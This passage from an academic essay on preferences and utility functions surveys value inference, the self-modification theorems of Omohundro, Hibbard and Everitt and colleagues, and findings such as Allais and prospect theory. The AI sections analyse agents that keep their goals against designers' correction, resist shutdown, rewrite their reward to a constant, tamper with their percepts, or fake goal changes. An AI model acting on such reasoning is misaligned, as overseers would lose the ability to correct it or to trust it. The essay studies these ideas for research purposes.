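One would expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate such contrivances. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and this takes very little extra code. So for some small number c,

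K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build the indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero, again with very little extra code:

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(π) + c.

Together these mean that the zero function and its planner are at most 2c longer than the simplest pair that fits. The same reasoning applies to the tailored function. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

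They also prove that reversing a pair hardly changes its length. If a walker's choices can be explained by saying that she wants to stay dry and usually chooses well, they can be explained about as simply by saying that she wants to get wet and usually chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the contrived ones, since it has to record each person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversal result matters most for the repair because it does not depend on this conjecture. Even if the reasonable explanation is the simplest of all, its reversed version is about as simple and attributes the opposite values to the person.

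Other measures of simplicity don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting the time a program takes to run, but the contrived pairs still do well. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would rule out the standard contrived pairs, but someone could get around this by using the zero function in half of all situations and the tailored function in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that a machine maximising a reward function it had inferred this way might do at least half as badly as the worst it could possibly do.

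Predictions don't let us choose between the explanations, because we can copy any prediction of the original function, such as that the walker will take her umbrella on Thursday, into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. We could favour the original function on the grounds that we needed it to find the prediction. That is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it uses a criterion other than simplicity and fit with behaviour. It also doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, from which we could have worked out the same prediction.

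Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people can never know what others want. People constantly judge each other's desires and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is open to question, since what the walker wants seems to be a fact about her rather than a matter of what ought to be. The way human minds evolved might also support the assumption that people don't systematically aim at the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related proposal, which treats many biases as an efficient use of limited thinking in the environments of our ancestors. They think it is extremely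 difficult to carry out and object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution favoured.

### Preferences as real states of mind

Mentalists can say that at most one of the explanations in the table is true, even if the walker's behaviour doesn't show which. Dietrich and List point out that people use the name "revealed preference" for two claims. One is that economists should test their theories only against choices. The other is that choices are all that exists for those theories to describe. An economist can accept the first claim without the second, just as archaeologists study pots and pans but have theories about the people who used them.

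Dietrich and List's main argument is that scientists provisionally accept whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions include relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real. Dietrich and List add that a theory can simplify a preference in the way that a physicist's model simplifies a planet.

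A behaviourist could reply that she does have independent reasons to doubt the theories, because she uses them only as convenient approximations. Dietrich and List expect few economists to say this, but it is reasonable given the experiments in which people violate expected utility theory. The argument also shows at most that people have preferences of some kind, so it doesn't show which explanation of the walker is correct.

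Mentalism does give a clear reason to reject the tailored function. On Dietrich and List's account, preferences motivate what an agent does. The walker's preference therefore has to exist before she acts, but we worked out the tailored function from what she had already done. She might happen to have wanted exactly those three acts, but we would need other evidence of that. The constant function could also be true of her, if she picks up her umbrella out of habit and doesn't care about the weather.

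Armstrong and Mindermann accept that looking inside an agent could help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, and she can call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are opposed, but either can lead her to call. She calls for the money if she judges by her cards and expects to win, and she calls for Bob's sake if she judges by his confident manner and expects to lose. Her calculations differ in the two cases, so someone who could read her algorithm could tell them apart.

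But this works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their labels suggest. A program might have a variable called "chance of winning", but nothing in a human brain has a label. Dietrich and List would add that the brain may be the wrong place to look. We explain why a cat comes to the kitchen by saying that it wants to eat and believes there is food there, and we can easily adjust the explanation if someone moves the food. Describing every step in the cat's nervous system would be hopelessly complicated and less useful.

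### What "actual values" can mean

Behaviourists can agree with the standard view that the walker gains nothing by writing down an easier function, since they think this changes only the summary of her choices. They have more trouble explaining why the constant function does not describe her. If choosing something shows only that she ranks it at least as high as the alternatives, no choice can count against the function. Every choice counts against it if choosing something shows that she ranks it strictly higher, but then Emily's random pick of the red mug would show that she preferred it.

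It is better to consider everything a person would be willing to choose. Economists represent this with a choice function, which picks out the acceptable options from each set of alternatives. Dietrich and List note that when no risk is involved and a person's dispositions are consistent enough, exactly one ranking fits them. If the walker would never be willing to go out unprotected when rain was certain and she had an umbrella, she isn't indifferent, and the constant function is false. A behaviourist can then use her "actual values" to mean this whole pattern of dispositions, over a list of outcomes that the theorist has fixed.

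This definition is workable, but a choice shows only which option she picked, not which others she would have accepted. Repeated choices are evidence against indifference only if we assume that an indifferent person chooses at random. Suppose she takes her umbrella on 20 days in a row when the chance of rain is 0.6. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would have about a one in a million chance of doing the same. But an indifferent person may always take her umbrella out of habit, as in the case of the indifferent planner.

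The definition also makes it hard to recognise mistakes. If the walker misread Wednesday's forecast, her choice doesn't reflect what she wanted. A behaviourist can leave Wednesday out of the record but needs a reason to, and the obvious one is that the walker wanted to stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar objection to revealed preference. They argue that failing to achieve a goal you could have achieved doesn't mean you wanted to fail.

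Mentalists can say directly that the walker wanted to stay dry and made a mistake, but they need a way to check this. Dietrich and List would allow evidence from new choices, people's reports, psychology and sometimes introspection. If we asked the walker and she said she had misread the forecast and was annoyed to be soaked, most people would believe her. But her answer is also behaviour, and a contrived planner could produce it from any reward function. To use it as evidence, mentalists have to assume that people usually know what they want and usually try to say so. That is reasonable in the walker's case, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people report about their values.

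## Which function should judge a change of function

Preferences can change, whether they are states of mind or patterns of choice, and a person can sometimes cause the change. She then has two utility functions to consider, the current function she has when she decides and the future function she will have afterwards. On the standard view she should decide by her current function, which is why the patient turned down the drug that would have made her indifferent. The preference adjustment machine is attractive only by the future function, because people who plug in are satisfied by the standard of preferences they don't have when they decide. Which function she should use is the first point on which the views described so far disagree.

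Some of the clearest work on this question concerns artificial agents. People usually need years to replace their values, but a program with access to its own code might do it in a single step.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will appear unless designers explicitly counteract it.

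Omohundro's argument depends on how long a change of goals lasts. If a program makes its algorithms more efficient, it will perform better from then on, which is an excellent change by its own goals. But if it alters those goals, even slightly, it may work against its present goals from then on. As he put it, the best way to maximise your utility is to "maximize your utility, not some other utility". In a talk on the same subject, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then fail at its original goal and actively work against it. An agent that could foresee this would refuse the change.

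Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep its old goal.

This is convincing as a prediction about goal-directed agents, but it doesn't show that current goals should take priority. If the arsonist succeeded, the book-burning agent would have the same reason to resist being turned back into a book lover. The argument supports whichever goal the agent happens to have, and someone who thinks the future function should count can say that both agents are using the wrong standard.

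Omohundro allowed some exceptions, which arise because an agent's utility function has to be physically stored. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. A stranger case is an agent whose utility is how long its stored utility function has the value zero. Judged by its current function, the agent would do best to replace that function with a constant zero, although Omohundro doubted that anyone would want to build such an agent.

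### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proposition about formal agents. His agent follows a policy, which is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks both an act and the policy to follow next. An ordinary agent picks the same policy every time. Leaving aside uncertainty about what the agent will observe, the value of a policy π after a history h is

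v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, h′).

Here u is the agent's utility function, π′ is the next policy that π selects, and h′ is the history one step later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent chooses the act and next policy with the highest value.

Hibbard proved that this agent never changes its policy, and so never changes its utility function. Switching to another policy could be strictly better than keeping the present one only if the other policy did strictly better after at least one possible next observation. That cannot happen, because the present policy already picks the best available act and successor after every observation.

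The proof assumes that the discount factor stays the same, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent switches only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends this last assumption by asking why an agent would go to the trouble of changing itself for no gain. The formula also assumes that the same u scores every step, including those after a change, so Hibbard's agent judges by its current function from the start.

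Hibbard says an agent improves its beliefs by looking back at what it has observed, but evaluates a change of goals by looking forward. This is his answer to the objection that the same reasoning would stop an agent from ever changing its beliefs, since it would have to use its current beliefs to evaluate the new ones. The walker who expected sun and got rain has evidence against her forecast, however confident she was. If desires represent nothing, as Hume held, observations could not count against a utility function in the same way. But someone who agrees with Millgram that people learn from experience what is worth wanting could reply that the future function may deserve more trust than the current one, because it draws on more experience.

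### A chess agent that can set its utility to 1

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, looked for situations in which Omohundro's argument fails. In their model, each action has two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁).

The first part, ǎₜ, is what the agent does in the world at step t. The second, uₜ₊₁, is the utility function it will have at the next step. To avoid changing itself, the agent picks the function it already has. The environment then sends back information, called a percept. Every utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The model is designed to exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any change at any time.

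Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designer hopes the agent will look for good moves, but it instead discovers a bug that lets it type a one-line command replacing its utility function with the constant function that always returns 1.

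Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will have at that point.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current function, and predicts its moves as if it would go on choosing them in the way it does now.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its current function, but takes into account that a new function would change its moves.

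Take a discount factor of 0.9. A score of n at every step, for ever, is then worth n/(1 − 0.9), or 10n. If good play earns 0.6 a step on average, it is worth 6. An agent with the constant function doesn't care which moves it makes, so suppose it earns only 0.05 a step, mostly by accident. The agent can make a good move and type the command in the same step, so that step still earns 0.6. By the current function, rewriting is therefore worth

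0.6 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.05) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05.

By the future function, rewriting earns 1 at every step and is worth 10.

| Kind of agent | What scores the future | How it predicts its later moves | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have at each step | Either way | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current function | As if nothing had changed | 6 | 6 |
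| Realistic | Its current function | From the function it will have | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, the realistic agent doesn't, and the ignorant agent has no preference because it expects to keep playing well either way. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty kinds, hedonistic or ignorant. An agent designed to optimise the utility of the moment at every step, as in reinforcement learning, has the hedonistic agent's incentive. Ignorant agents typically come from designs that treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

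### The three theorems

Each row of the table illustrates a theorem. By Theorem 14, always choosing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent in every situation, whatever the agent does in the world. No step can score above 1 and this policy scores 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. The agent can therefore play chess terribly without lowering the value it assigns to its policy.

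Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might come to care only about surviving, so as to keep collecting perfect scores, and could be hard to stop. They add that it might instead not mind being switched off, and leave open which would happen. The answer seems to depend on how the new function treats being switched off. If the agent gets no more scores once it is off, a longer life gives a higher total, so the function isn't constant over all outcomes and the agent has a reason to resist. If the function gives the same total whether or not the agent is switched off, the agent has no reason to resist.

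By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at some point. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not, and it could seriously damage itself without expecting to. Its only mistake is in prediction, since it uses the same utility function as the realistic agent.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose acts that are just as good by its original function. The proof relies on the agent giving every percept some probability. If the next policy would act worse after some percept, adopting it would lower the agent's expected score, so an optimal agent wouldn't switch. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might contain bad instructions for situations that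 never arise.

Theorem 16 goes further than Hibbard's result. Hibbard showed that an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement will stay as it is, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this also holds for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 rules out harmful changes however the agent breaks ties, but it permits harmless ones, such as rewriting code to run faster while producing the same moves.

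Any way of acting has a utility function tailored to it, so an agent that can choose any utility function can give itself any policy. This is why Everitt and colleagues can treat changes of policy and changes of utility function almost as one problem.

### What the theorems assume

The hedonistic agent prefers 10 to 6, but the two numbers come from different functions. The model makes them comparable by limiting every function to scores between 0 and 1 for each step. If the bug had let the agent install only a function that always returns 0.5, rewriting would have been worth 5 and the agent would have kept playing chess, even though that function expresses the same indifference as one that always returns 1. The realistic agent doesn't have this problem, because 6 and 1.05 both come from its current function, and a positive affine transformation of that function would leave them in the same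 order.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They measure performance by the expected score on the original function, which is what a realistic agent maximises. Theorem 16 also shows that the agent won't undermine itself later, but it doesn't show that the original function is the right one to judge by. If they had measured performance by whatever function the agent has at each step, the hedonistic agent would have scored perfectly. Choosing which function to judge by therefore requires arguments beyond the theorems.

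The theorems also don't cover an agent that tampers with its percepts. Instead of changing its utility function, the chess agent could alter the chess program to give high rewards for losing. This would be a success by its current function, which scores rewards. Omohundro describes a similar chess robot with a register in memory that counts its wins. Changing the register achieves nothing if the robot's utility depends on what happens in actual games, but if its utility is the number in the register, it can skip the chess and keep raising the number. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent that does this hasn't abandoned its goal, and that people were mistaken about what the goal was.

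Hibbard's remedy is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of the world, which it learns from its observations. In one example, the agent scores 1 when its last action matches the position of an observable switch, and 0 otherwise. By watching the switch, it can guarantee a match on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. It therefore has a reason to keep its observations accurate. Hibbard supports the approach with two examples but no general proof, and notes that this reason disappears once an agent can predict its environment perfectly without observing it.

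A realistic agent will also protect a bad function as carefully as a good one. If its designers discover that they specified its goals wrongly, it will resist correction. If they planned for its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it will want to stop learning. These decisions are right by its current function, so anyone who thinks they are mistakes must be judging by a different standard. The theorems describe ideal agents that maximise expected utility exactly and know how each act would change them, and don't show what less perfect systems would do.

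### Weighing both functions

A natural compromise is to judge the change by both functions. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people as adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives her current worldview relative to the one she expects to have.

In the simplest case there are two worldviews and two actions, each best by one of the worldviews. Let α be the weight that a person's present outlook gives to worldview 1, so that α = 1 means she holds worldview 1 completely and α = 0 means she holds worldview 2. Write U(α, x) for the score of action x on that outlook, and z(α) for the action she would then take. If she looks only one step ahead, she chooses her next outlook, α′, to maximise

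(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′)).

Both terms evaluate what she would do after the change, the first by her future utility function and the second by her current one. A high λ gives more weight to the current function, so it means she is inflexible. Only the current function counts at λ = 1, as for the realistic chess agent, and only the future function counts at λ = 0, as for the hedonistic one.

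Consider a banker who cares about status and could come to care about a quiet life, in which case she would leave to run a small farm. Staying at the bank scores 4 by her present outlook. The farm scores 1 by her present outlook and 9 by the new one. If she keeps her outlook, the formula gives 4 whatever λ is. If she switches, it gives

9(1 − λ) + 1λ = 9 − 8λ,

which is more than 4 when λ is below 0.625.

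Someone already partly drawn to the quiet life might switch even if she is less flexible than that. Let λ and α both be 0.8, and let banking score 2 by the quiet outlook. By her present mixture, banking scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 and the farm scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, so on the standard view she should stay. By the formula, committing fully to banking scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 3.68 and committing fully to the quiet life scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.88, so she should go. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in cases like this a mixed outlook is never best, because for any given action, fully adopting the outlook that suits it better raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

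### Where the compromise leads

A person who gives nearly all the weight to her current function ends up close to the standard view when each way of life goes best with its own outlook. Bernheim and colleagues show that a person who is inflexible enough will keep her present outlook if it suits her present action better than any other outlook would.

It is false when the new outlook gives higher scores to everything. Suppose the quiet outlook scores banking at 6 instead of 2, and the farm at 9 as before. A banker with λ = 0.9 won't switch completely, because moving to the farm would then score 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 4 for not changing. But if she moves halfway to the quiet outlook, the bank and the farm both score 5 by the mixture, so she can stay at the bank, and this change scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. Going the rest of the way then scores 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4, compared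 with 5 for staying where she is. She ends up on the farm, which her original outlook scored at 1.

This banker looks only one step ahead. Bernheim and colleagues prove that people who foresee the whole sequence also end up with the happier worldview, as long as λ is below 1, though it may take them a long time. Even a small weight on the future function can therefore have a large effect in the end. If these people can also choose how flexible to be, those who aren't yet ready to give up their old way of life make themselves as inflexible as possible, which slows the change.

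The theory also suggests another reading of the fox and the grapes. Two ways of life may each go best with their own outlook. If so, and one way of life becomes unavailable for long enough, people will adopt the outlook that suits the other and keep it after the restriction ends. Unlike Elster's fox, they choose the change and know why they are making it. A critic could still object that whoever imposed the restriction chose their values for them.

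Bernheim and colleagues show that someone who mixes the two standpoints can't switch endlessly between, say, banking and farming if she expects each change to be permanent. When she switches, she accepts a loss by her old function, so her new life must score higher by her new function than her old life did by her old one. In the first example, the score of her current life by her current function rises from 4 to 9. Each switch must raise this score, so with a limited number of actions she must eventually stop switching.

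### The missing common scale

The formula adds a score from one function to a score from another. Divide every number on the quiet outlook by 3, so that the farm scores 3. This is a positive affine transformation, but switching now scores

3(1 − λ) + 1λ = 3 − 2λ,

which is below 4 for every value of λ. At λ = 0.5, the banker should have switched when the farm scored 9, because 5 is more than 4. Now she should stay, because 2 is less than 4. None of her preferences has changed, before or after the switch.

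So the theory needs something besides preferences to fix the scale. Bernheim and colleagues say that one worldview "happiness-dominates" another when it gives higher scores throughout, which suggests reading the numbers as amounts of happiness. On that reading, the farmer is happier than the banker and the formula weighs a real gain, but supporting that claim takes evidence about happiness, which the two rankings don't provide. If the numbers have no such meaning, an outlook could score higher only because someone wrote it in larger numbers. For example, if the banker expected to go on acting as she does now, adopting a constant function set at 10 would score 10(1 − λ) + 4λ, which is more than 4 unless λ is 1.

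Setting the scale by convention doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that under each outlook the best available action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Staying then scores 1 and switching scores 1 − λ. The best action has the same score under every outlook, so the banker never gains by moving to another one. This seemingly neutral convention turns the compromise back into the standard view for everyone except a person with λ = 0, who is indifferent.

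Philosophers face the same difficulty when they compare the well-being of different people. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine a response that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi in 1953. It relies on extended preferences, which are preferences over situations that include what the people in them prefer. The banker might compare being a banker with a banker's tastes to being a farmer with a farmer's tastes. This puts the two lives on one scale, but that scale represents her present extended preferences. If she prefers the farmer's life, tastes included, her current function already favours the switch. The farmer she would become might have different extended preferences, and the banker would again have to decide whose to use.

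*The view from manywhere*, an article on preferences that depend on context, favours a kind of bargain between a person's current self and the future self she imagines. It discusses whether to order dessert on a rainy day after a journal has rejected your paper. Some bargaining rules avoid the problem of scale. For example, the two sides could multiply their gains over what each would get without a deal, and choose the option with the highest product. Dividing one side's numbers by 3 divides every product by 3, so the choice stays the same.

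This works less well for the banker. If she will stay at the bank unless the two sides agree, her current self can veto the switch, and she will, because she loses 3 by her current function. If the default is the farm, the farmer has the veto. Also, the person who regrets or doesn't regret the dessert will exist this afternoon whatever you order, but the farmer will exist only if the banker decides to become her.

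### Changes that score higher on the current function

An agent that judges a change by its current utility function may still have reason to make it. Omohundro's most important exception to keeping the current function, which he credits to Carl Shulman, arises when other agents can see the function and respond to it. An agent could add a desire for revenge on anyone who harms it, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and reveal this desire to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes it, the new desire works as a deterrent.

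Miller and colleagues develop the idea with a simple game. Alice can be nice or mean to an artificial agent, which promises to reward her if she is nice. But once she has been nice, the agent has nothing to gain by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she is mean. Both could have done better if the agent had been able to bind itself to its promise.

Suppose the agent's original function gives 10 if Alice is nice and 4 if she is mean, and subtracts 3 if the agent gives her the reward. Being nice lowers Alice's own utility by 1, and the reward raises it by 2. Without any change, she is mean and the agent gets 4. Now suppose the agent rewrites its function to subtract 5 for breaking a promise. If Alice is nice, the new function gives 10 − 3 = 7 for giving the reward and 10 − 5 = 5 for withholding it, so the agent will give it. If Alice can see this, she will be nice. The result also scores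 7 on the original function, which subtracts only the 3 for the reward. The agent should therefore make the change, and it can conclude this without a common scale for the two functions, because both 7 and 4 come from the original one.

The change helps only if Alice has good reason to believe in it. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent has changed, she expects to gain 0.8 from the reward and lose 1 from the effort, so she will be mean. The agent would do even better by pretending to change, since it could then collect 10 without rewarding her. This is why Miller and colleagues require an agent's utility function to be at least partly observable. In a story that opens their paper, the paperclip-making machine rewrites its code to be easier for people to understand, because they might otherwise suspect it of faking its concern for them.

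A good reputation could sometimes serve the same purpose, since an agent that expects to meet Alice again may keep its word to protect future deals. Miller and colleagues reply that the gain from cheating is sometimes too large for this to work. The ability to rewrite itself also makes an agent's reputation a weaker guarantee, because an agent that cheated could regain trust by visibly changing its function afterwards.

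Threats work in the same way but carry a greater risk. Suppose an attack would lower the agent's utility by 20 and has an even chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10. If a visible desire for revenge would reduce the chance of an attack to one in ten, and taking revenge would lower utility by another 5, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. The change is therefore worth making by the agent's current function. But if the attack happens anyway, the agent will lose another 5 on revenge that achieves nothing of value by its original function.

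These cases don't contradict the theorems, because both proofs exclude them. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, but Alice's behaviour depends on those modifications. The agent in her game is still realistic in their sense, because it scores the future by its current function and correctly predicts that adopting a different function would lead to a future that its current function scores higher.

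A series of such changes could take an agent far from its original goals. The machine in the story first gives equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires, and then a third each to paperclips, its programmers and humanity as a whole. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone else to keep its original function, since it needn't care how others treat it. They think that many equally powerful rivals, for whom falling slightly behind could be fatal, would trade away almost all of their original goals and end up with nearly the same utility function. Even this could be the better choice by the original function, if the alternative was a universe with no paperclips. But after the first change, the agent judges the next one by the mixed function, and could accept a loss of paperclips for the sake of people. An agent that wants only paperclips should therefore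 consider where the whole series is likely to end before it makes the first change.

An agent might occasionally have strategic reasons to become indifferent too. Nobody can threaten an agent that ranks all outcomes equally, much as Epictetus thought that nobody could be master of a person who wanted nothing others could withhold. The machine in the story protects itself from blackmail less drastically, by assigning an enormous loss of utility to ever giving in. It therefore still has a reason to make paperclips, which an indifferent machine would not have.

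## Whether people have a utility function to report

The views described so far also disagree about whether people have a utility function to report. The agents in the theorems about self-modification start with one, but a person has one only if her preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have collected many choices that seem to violate these conditions. If no function fits a person's preferences, then on the standard view none is correct, and she might conclude that a constant function is no worse than any other.

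### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe the version Savage discussed, in which people imagine two situations and choose a gamble in each.

| Situation | Option | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
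| 1 | Gamble 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Gamble 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second. Suppose someone who does so maximises expected utility, and write h for her utility of $2,500,000, m for $500,000 and z for nothing. Her preference for Gamble 1 implies

m > 0.10h + 0.89m + 0.01z, and so 0.11m > 0.10h + 0.01z.

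Her preference for Gamble 4 implies

0.10h + 0.90z > 0.11m + 0.89z, and so 0.10h + 0.01z > 0.11m.

No values of h, m and z satisfy both, so the contradiction remains even if she is cautious or the first half million matters most to her. Her preferences break the independence condition.

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a similar pair of problems with much smaller sums. In one problem, 82 per cent took the sure thing, and in the other, 83 per cent took the counterpart of Gamble 4.

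Savage made the same choices when he first saw the problem. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would settle all four gambles. Ticket 1 pays $500,000 in Gambles 1 and 3 and nothing in Gambles 2 and 4. Tickets 2 to 11 pay $500,000 in Gambles 1 and 3 and $2,500,000 in Gambles 2 and 4. The other 89 tickets pay $500,000 in Gambles 1 and 2 and nothing in Gambles 3 and 4. The two situations differ only in what those 89 tickets pay, which his choice in either situation can't affect. Savage decided that he had made a mistake and switched to Gamble 3. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because he believed certainty had value in itself.

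### Preferences that seem to run in a circle

Early experiments had found no clear violations of transitivity. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce some with five gambles, each paying either a sum of money or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

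Each card gave the payoff in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so nobody could calculate exactly. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose e over a. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

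He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair, knowing that they would play one of their choices for real. The first student took a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85 per cent, c over d in 80 per cent and d over e in 85 per cent, but took a over e in only 15 per cent. Six of the eight made circular choices like these, and the pattern was statistically significant for five of them. Afterwards, the students said they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

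Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable circular preferences, not how common they are. Of 36 other students, 13 passed his screening test on these gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that such data show circular preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching. Her rankings are all transitive: A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday, and C, A, B on Friday.

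If a person's choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, the proportions must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser only just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that violations of the condition occur about as often as expected by chance. Birnbaum (2010) tested the kind of rule Tversky thought his students were using, and found few people whose choices fitted it.

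The evidence for circular preferences is therefore weaker than Tversky's results suggest. But someone whose ranking changes from one trial to the next doesn't have a single utility function either, unless something more stable explains the changes, as the adviser's wish for a short walk does. Tversky's students saw the same gambles under the same conditions each week, and it is harder to think of a stable wish that would favour gamble a on one trial and gamble b on the next.

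### Preference reversals

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. Later the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

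Several later experiments found the same reversal, and Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, explains why it is a problem for the theory of rational choice. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If the prices show what the bets are worth to her, her preferences are circular, because she values the long shot the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, values $4 the same as the safe bet, and prefers the safe bet to the long shot. The other possibility is that choosing and pricing bring out different rankings. Each ranking might then be consistent, but no single utility function would match both.

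This second possibility also affects the method of building a utility function from a person's answers. The holidaymaker's utility of 3/4 for Bangkok came from choices between Bangkok and a lottery. If a different form of question would have given 1/2, we can't tell from the method alone which number is hers.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran an experiment with coffee mugs that shows how much the reference point can matter. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was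 $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The sellers already had a mug, so taking the money meant losing it rather than just failing to gain one.

Tversky and Kahneman published a revised version in 1992, with estimates based on the choices of 25 graduate students. The value function, using their median estimates, is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

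The exponent makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

People also treat probabilities as if some were larger or smaller than they are. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where the median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.055, and a 99 per cent chance gets only about 0.91. Moving from 99 per cent to certainty therefore adds far more weight than one percentage point.

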